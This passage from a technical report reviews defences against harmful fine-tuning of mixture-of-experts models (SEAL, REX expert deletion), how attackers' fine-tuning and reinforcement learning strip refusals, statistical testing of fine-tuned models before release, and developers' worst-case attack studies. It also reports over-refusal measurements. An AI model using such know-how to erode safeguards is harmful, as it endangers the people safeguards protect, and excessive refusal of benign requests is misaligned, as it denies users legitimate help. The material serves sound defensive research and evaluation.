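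Much of the benefit seems to come from the models being safer before the attack, not from resisting it. The SEAL version of Qwen1.5-MoE complied with 15.6% of harmful requests before the attack, and its rate then rose by about 59 points, the same as the original's. With SEAL, DeepSeekMoE's rate rose from 8.5% to 86.5%, much more than the original's 33-point rise, so almost all of the safety that SEAL had added was gone. Only GLM with SEAL and Qwen3.5 with SEAL++ had clearly smaller rises than their originals. This comparison is rough because the requests may differ before and after the attack.

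The extra penalty in SEAL++ helped a lot on Qwen3.5, hurt on GLM and made little difference on the other two models. Meng and colleagues introduced it mainly to protect against attacks that disable particular neurons, so there was no strong reason to expect it to help here.

It's also unclear whether the benefit came from training the shared experts in particular, since training any part of the model on 41,251 safety comparisons might have weakened the attack by a similar amount. Meng and colleagues compared shared experts with routed ones on Qwen1.5-MoE, using the same data and about the same number of trained parameters. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 27.5% to 13.1% when they trained the shared experts with the SEAL++ method, to 22.2% when they trained routed ones, and to 8.2% when they trained both. The shared experts therefore seem to be a good place to train refusal,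 but the comparison didn't include harmful fine-tuning, so it can't show that refusal training withstands such fine-tuning any better there.

SEAL also made Qwen3.5 more vulnerable to the loss of safety-related neurons in its routed experts. When Meng and colleagues disabled these neurons, the original model complied with 5.9% of harmful requests and the SEAL version with 13.2%. Qwen3.5's shared expert is small, with 512 neurons per layer against 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE, and most of the model's safety appears to depend on its routed experts. SEAL requires shared experts, which models such as Mixtral and OLMoE lack.

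The average score on five general-ability benchmarks fell by at most 1.4 points. As with MESA, none of these benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests.

### Why fine-tuning can overwrite an expert that is always active

The router can't bypass a shared expert, but fine-tuning can still change the expert's weights. Once the developer merges the LoRA matrices, they become part of the model's ordinary weights, and the attacker's loss doesn't include the SEAL++ penalty.

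The shared expert may even be easier to overwrite because it is always active. Qwen1.5-MoE sends each token to four of 60 routed experts, so a routed expert gets a gradient from one training token in 15 on average, while the shared expert gets one from every token. If all 300 training examples reward compliance, every token can push the shared expert in that direction, while some routed experts might hardly change.

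The attack can also succeed when a shared expert's weights don't change, because routed experts trained to comply with harmful requests can outweigh its output, and changes in attention can alter its input.

Someone who fine-tunes a SEAL model in good faith could freeze the shared experts, as PEFT's usual defaults do. This might preserve more of SEAL's protection than the table suggests, but Meng and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on harmful data with every weight trainable. Freezing the shared experts wouldn't guarantee safety either, since OLMoE lost considerable safety when only its attention weights were trained.

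### Moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer deletes

The methods above all try to make a model refuse. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to ensure that the released model knows less that would be dangerous to reveal. An attacker who removes its refusals would then gain less. Their method, REX, gathers hazardous knowledge in a set of new experts and deletes those experts before release:

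1. Count how often the model uses each expert on hazardous text, such as a biosecurity corpus, and on general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference. The copies become the removable experts, and REX scales down the originals they came from.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the removable experts switched off. The router learns from both, and two extra losses push it to send hazardous text to the removable experts and keep general text away from them.
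3. Delete the removable experts.
4. Clean up what remains with RMU, an existing unlearning method, which pushes the model's hidden states on hazardous text towards a random direction.

A developer can keep the removable experts and attach them again for authorised users, such as biosecurity researchers.

Jin and colleagues measured the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. Guessing scores 25% on this test. They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on the biology part of the test.

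| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After deletion, before the clean-up | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| After deletion and clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the removable experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Clean-up alone, after ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

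The paper's headline result is that Qwen3.5 rises only from 32.4% to 42.8% under fine-tuning. That result is for a developer who fine-tunes with the removable experts attached and deletes them afterwards, so much of any hazardous knowledge the training brings back goes into experts the public never receives. For someone who fine-tunes the released model, which lacks those experts, the figure is 63.0%.

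In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, this is almost exactly the score after deletion alone. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the clean-up, even though the data had nothing to do with biology, but left the deletion intact. Gemma 4 kept some of the clean-up's effect as well. So did all three models on the cybersecurity part of the test, where they scored about 36% after fine-tuning, compared with 51–59% originally.

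This is the most encouraging evidence in the group that a change to the experts can outlast someone else's training. With the clean-up alone, the models ended 16 points higher on biology. But an accuracy of 63% is still well above guessing. All of these runs also used ordinary instructions, so they don't show what happens when someone fine-tunes the model on hazardous text, which could teach it the missing knowledge again.

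Deleting the experts also lowers MMLU scores. The released Qwen3.5 scored 77.2%, compared with 82.4% for the original. In each model's biology version, more than half of the loss was in biology and health subjects. That loss may be acceptable in a coding assistant but not in a medical one.

REX also covers only the subjects the developer chose. A model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous biology can still write a threatening message or help with fraud if fine-tuning weakens its refusals. It can also work from hazardous material that a user pastes into the prompt.

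## Testing a fine-tuned model before release

No known method guarantees that an MoE model will still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, so whoever releases the fine-tuned model should first compare its safety with that of the aligned model it came from. Small tests can miss a loss of safety. Detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 5% takes about 600 harmful requests, six times as many as JailbreakBench contains. The result also depends on the judge used to grade the answers, because two judges can disagree about whether fine-tuning made the same model safer.

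### The procedure

1. Before training, choose the test requests, the judge and the largest acceptable rise in unsafe answers. Run the aligned model with the finished product's system prompt. Save its answers and, for the harmful requests, the experts and weights that the router chose in every layer.
2. Fine-tune the model, saving a checkpoint at least once per pass over the data.
3. Run each candidate checkpoint on the same harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on tests of the task itself. Record the routing on the harmful requests again.
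4. Train a control copy on clean data with the same settings, and test it in the same way.
5. Compare the candidate with the aligned model and decide. Confirm the result on harmful requests that played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

The final test needs fresh requests because the checkpoint with the lowest score got it partly by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints each answer 5% of harmful requests unsafely, and their scores on 100 requests vary independently. The lowest of the ten scores will then be 2% or less about 70% of the time.

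Saved checkpoints allow early stopping, and it is hard to predict which stage of training will be the least safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small dense models on ordinary instructions for five passes through the data. Compliance with harmful requests jumped at first, then stayed high or kept rising. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small dense models on tasks with checkable answers. Safety usually fell in the first two passes and then improved.

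The studies' different judges probably explain part of this. Both include Llama-3.2-1B. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained it on Alpaca, it produced less unsafe content after the fifth pass than after the first, but its compliance rose.

Customers who test a model through a hosted fine-tuning service may be measuring the provider's filters as well as the model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness fell, which they attribute to OpenAI's extra safety measures. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions, and the researchers had to drop ten questions. It makes sense to warn the provider before testing.

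### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Contents | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests in ten categories | Share of answers that a judge marks unsafe |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests covering uses that AI companies prohibit | Grade from 1 to 5, often reported as the share with the worst grade |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests that a model should refuse | Whether the model refused and, if not, how specific and convincing its answer was |
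| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful ones for contrast | Refusals of the harmless requests, and sometimes answers to the harmful ones |

JailbreakBench's requests are worded plainly, so a tester who wants to measure resistance to jailbreaks has to add the jailbreaks separately. An "XSTest score" can also mean different things. Liang and colleagues used XSTest to measure refusals of harmless requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only its 200 harmful requests.

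A test needs both harmful and benign requests, because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe on the harmful ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine models on another benchmark, FORTRESS. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the adversarial requests (96.0%) but only 55.1% on the benign ones, where the other eight models scored at least 90%.

All nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, so it hardly separates them. It can still be useful for a before-and-after comparison, since a drop from 98% would stand out. (In that comparison a higher score is safer. Many papers report StrongREJECT the other way round.)

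None of the four benchmarks is designed to detect emergent misalignment. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) has an AI agent compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent must check refusals, whether the model gives harmful answers to harmless requests, and whether any misbehaviour spreads beyond one subject. A human tester can check for the same problems by asking a few dozen open-ended questions on subjects unrelated to the training data.

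### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Yan and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised its rate of harmful answers by 8.7 points. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model on GSM8K with LoRA, the rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The teams used different requests, training settings and judges, any of which could explain the opposite results.

The judges measure different things, and studies use different cutoffs. Llama Guard, which Kim and colleagues also used, marks answers that contain unsafe content. The judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, marks answers that comply with the request. On a five-point scale, Qi and colleagues counted only scores of 5, while Yan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or higher.

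An answer can comply without being dangerous. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for political insults, it made a vague remark about the economy, and the SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested the same answers for both compliance and unsafe content, and found that compliance was generally more common.

Changing the test requests can reverse a conclusion even with the same judge. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests from BeaverTails.

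Judges are least reliable when fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to write. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the share of answers that Llama Guard marked unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the model had started to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard often marked those letters unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, so it can reveal incoherent answers. They also suggest putting the harmful requests into the task's own format, such as multiple choice.

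When unsafe answers are rare, even a good judge can flag more safe answers than unsafe ones. Suppose a model answers 2% of requests unsafely, and the judge catches 90% of those answers but also flags 3% of the safe ones. The measured unsafe rate will be 4.7%, and more than 60% of the flagged answers will be safe. A test with 600 requests would produce about 28 flagged answers, few enough for a person to read them all.

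### How many requests are enough

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers is unsafe, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Unsafe answers | Interval with 100 requests | Interval with 600 requests |
|---|---|---|
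| 0% | 0–3.7% | 0–0.6% |
| 5% | 2.2–11.2% | 3.5–7.0% |
| 17% | 10.9–25.5% | 14.2–20.2% |

A perfect score on 100 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%. The "rule of three" gives 3% because it is a one-sided limit. To bring the upper confidence limit below 1%, a model would need a perfect score on 381 requests.

Detecting a change takes more requests than estimating one rate. If the true rate rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with an average of $\bar p$, each model needs about

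$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

requests for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. For a rise from 2% to 5%, this comes to 588. With 100 requests, the chance of detecting the same rise is below 20%.

The formula treats the two models' answers as unrelated, but both models receive the same requests, so a tester can instead count the requests whose outcome changed. If fine-tuning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. In the best case, where every change is from safe to unsafe, about 260 requests are enough. If the outcomes are unrelated, the number returns to about 590, so it is sensible to plan for 600.

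Kim and colleagues' results for OLMoE show that 100 requests can be too few to detect a small loss of safety. The aligned model gave no unsafe answers, and the version trained on SAMSum with SafeMoE gave five. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the test can't establish whether SafeMoE preserved all of OLMoE's safety or lost a few percentage points of it.

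Reaching 600 requests requires combining benchmarks and adding requests written for the product. Testers should check the combined set for near-duplicates, since SORRY-Bench itself draws on ten earlier benchmarks.

### Variation between runs

These intervals account only for chance in which requests are in the test. Chance in training and sampling also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times with different random seeds and tested them on SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of requests after one run and 82% after another, with the same data and settings.

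When developers test the same checkpoint they release, variation between random seeds doesn't add error to the result. But a good result from one run doesn't apply to the next, even on identical data, so each new run needs its own test. Showing that one training method is safer than another requires several runs of each.

Results also vary between repeated tests of the same model, and Fraser and colleagues found that they generally vary more after fine-tuning. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each request by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of requests, and recommends at least three answers per request. For requests that a model answered at least once, an attacker would need a median of two attempts. Reporting the share of requests that received any unsafe answer, alongside the average rate, is therefore useful. If a model answers a request unsafely 10% of the time,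 there is a 41% chance that five attempts will produce at least one unsafe answer.

Extra answers don't replace extra requests. If the answers to one request have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ answers to each of $n$ requests carry as much information about the average rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.8$, three answers to each of 100 requests are worth only 115.

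*The Instability of Safety* also found that answers were most stable at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. That stability makes zero a good setting for comparing checkpoints. Fraser and colleagues argue for testing every setting users can choose, because their Llama models complied more often at 0.7 than at zero. The release decision should therefore depend on tests at the settings the product will allow.

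The open models in both fine-tuning studies are dense and have at most 8 billion parameters. An MoE model might be less consistent, because a tiny numerical difference can change which expert ranks last among those selected. Nobody seems to have measured this after fine-tuning. Running both versions on the same software at the same numerical precision at least removes one source of difference.

### What to use as a control

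A control model separates the effect of the data from the effect of the training recipe. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It lost far less safety than the copies trained on the original answers, so most of the damage came from the content of those original answers rather than from the fine-tuning process.

Someone with a customer's dataset can do the same, or use a trusted dataset of similar size and format. Suppose the aligned model gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, the control to 4% and the candidate to 9%. Of the 7-point rise, about 2 points then come from the recipe and the other 5 from the data. A lower learning rate might reduce the recipe's share, but the release decision should still depend on the full rise.

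### Making the decision

A model shouldn't pass merely because the test found no significant difference, since small tests rarely find one. A better rule is to pass it only if the whole 95% interval for the rise lies below the limit chosen in advance. If $b$ of $n$ requests changed from safe to unsafe and $c$ changed back, the interval is roughly

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

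Suppose a model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase in unsafe answers is below 3 percentage points, and unsafe answers rise from 2% to 3%. If 10 of 600 answers change from safe to unsafe and 4 change from unsafe to safe, the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points and the model passes. If 2 of 100 answers become unsafe and 1 becomes safe, the interval runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points and the model fails. There is no generally accepted limit, and 3 points may be far too high for a model that teenagers will use.

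If the model fails, the routing records help testers decide what to try next. There is no general threshold for how much change counts as a shift in routing, so the best comparison is with the control and with the drift on harmless requests.

| Reading | Likely cause | Next step | Status of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals down, routing moved | Rerouting, or a change in attention that causes both | Restore the aligned model's routing and recount refusals. If they return, retrain with a routing penalty | Supported: drift and harmfulness rose together in three models. Conjecture: rerouting caused this particular loss |
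| Refusals down, routing steady | Changed attention, routed experts or shared experts | Check top-$k$ overlap, then restore each part's original weights in turn | Supported: experts can lose refusals with little change in routing. Conjecture: which part is responsible |
| Refusals steady, routing moved | Drift that doesn't affect refusal, or a loss that the test missed | Add jailbreaks, new topics and longer conversations | Supported: SafeDelta restored many of OLMoE's refusals while drift remained. Conjecture: the model is now more fragile |
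| Over-refusal up | Safety examples that are too numerous or too broad | Read the refusals, add helpful answers to similar harmless requests, and retrain | Supported for safety training, which had this effect on OLMoE and Qwen3. Conjecture for ordinary task data |
| Unsafe score up, answers incoherent | Overfitting to a narrow answer format | Read the answers, measure perplexity and test in the task's format | Supported in small dense models |

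If a fine-tuned model refuses less often but its routing has stayed steady, the shared experts are worth checking early. In four MoE models, Meng and colleagues found that safety-related neurons were 63–89% as dense in the shared experts as in the routed ones.

The results should go into the model's documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes a safety comparison with the base model, the size of the test set, the judge and the date. For an MoE model, the documentation should also include which weights the training could change and how much it changed the routing.

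### Worst-case tests by developers

A developer who publishes weights also has to consider what other people's fine-tuning could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, before its release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

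The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities largely intact. They then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using a terminal.

The training improved biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It barely improved the cybersecurity scores, where most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The attacked versions mostly scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. On biology, they scored at best slightly above other open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that these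 results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This test measures capability and assumes the model's refusals have been removed, so it can't show whether a company's own fine-tuned chatbot is safe. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a lower limit, because larger datasets or better tools might have drawn more capability out of the model. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, because small increases in risk could add up to a large one over a series of releases.

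Thinking Machines ran a similar study on Inkling, an MoE model with 975 billion parameters that it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Inkling's model card mentions versions with suppressed refusals and states that the ordinary model sometimes complies with role-play and indirect requests. It advises developers to run their own safety evaluation before deployment.

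Neither developer can show that its attack was the worst possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests under malicious fine-tuning but says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Releasing a model in stages gives the developer a chance to correct some mistakes. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced another MoE model, initially available only through the company's fine-tuning service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished. Until then it could withdraw access, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.
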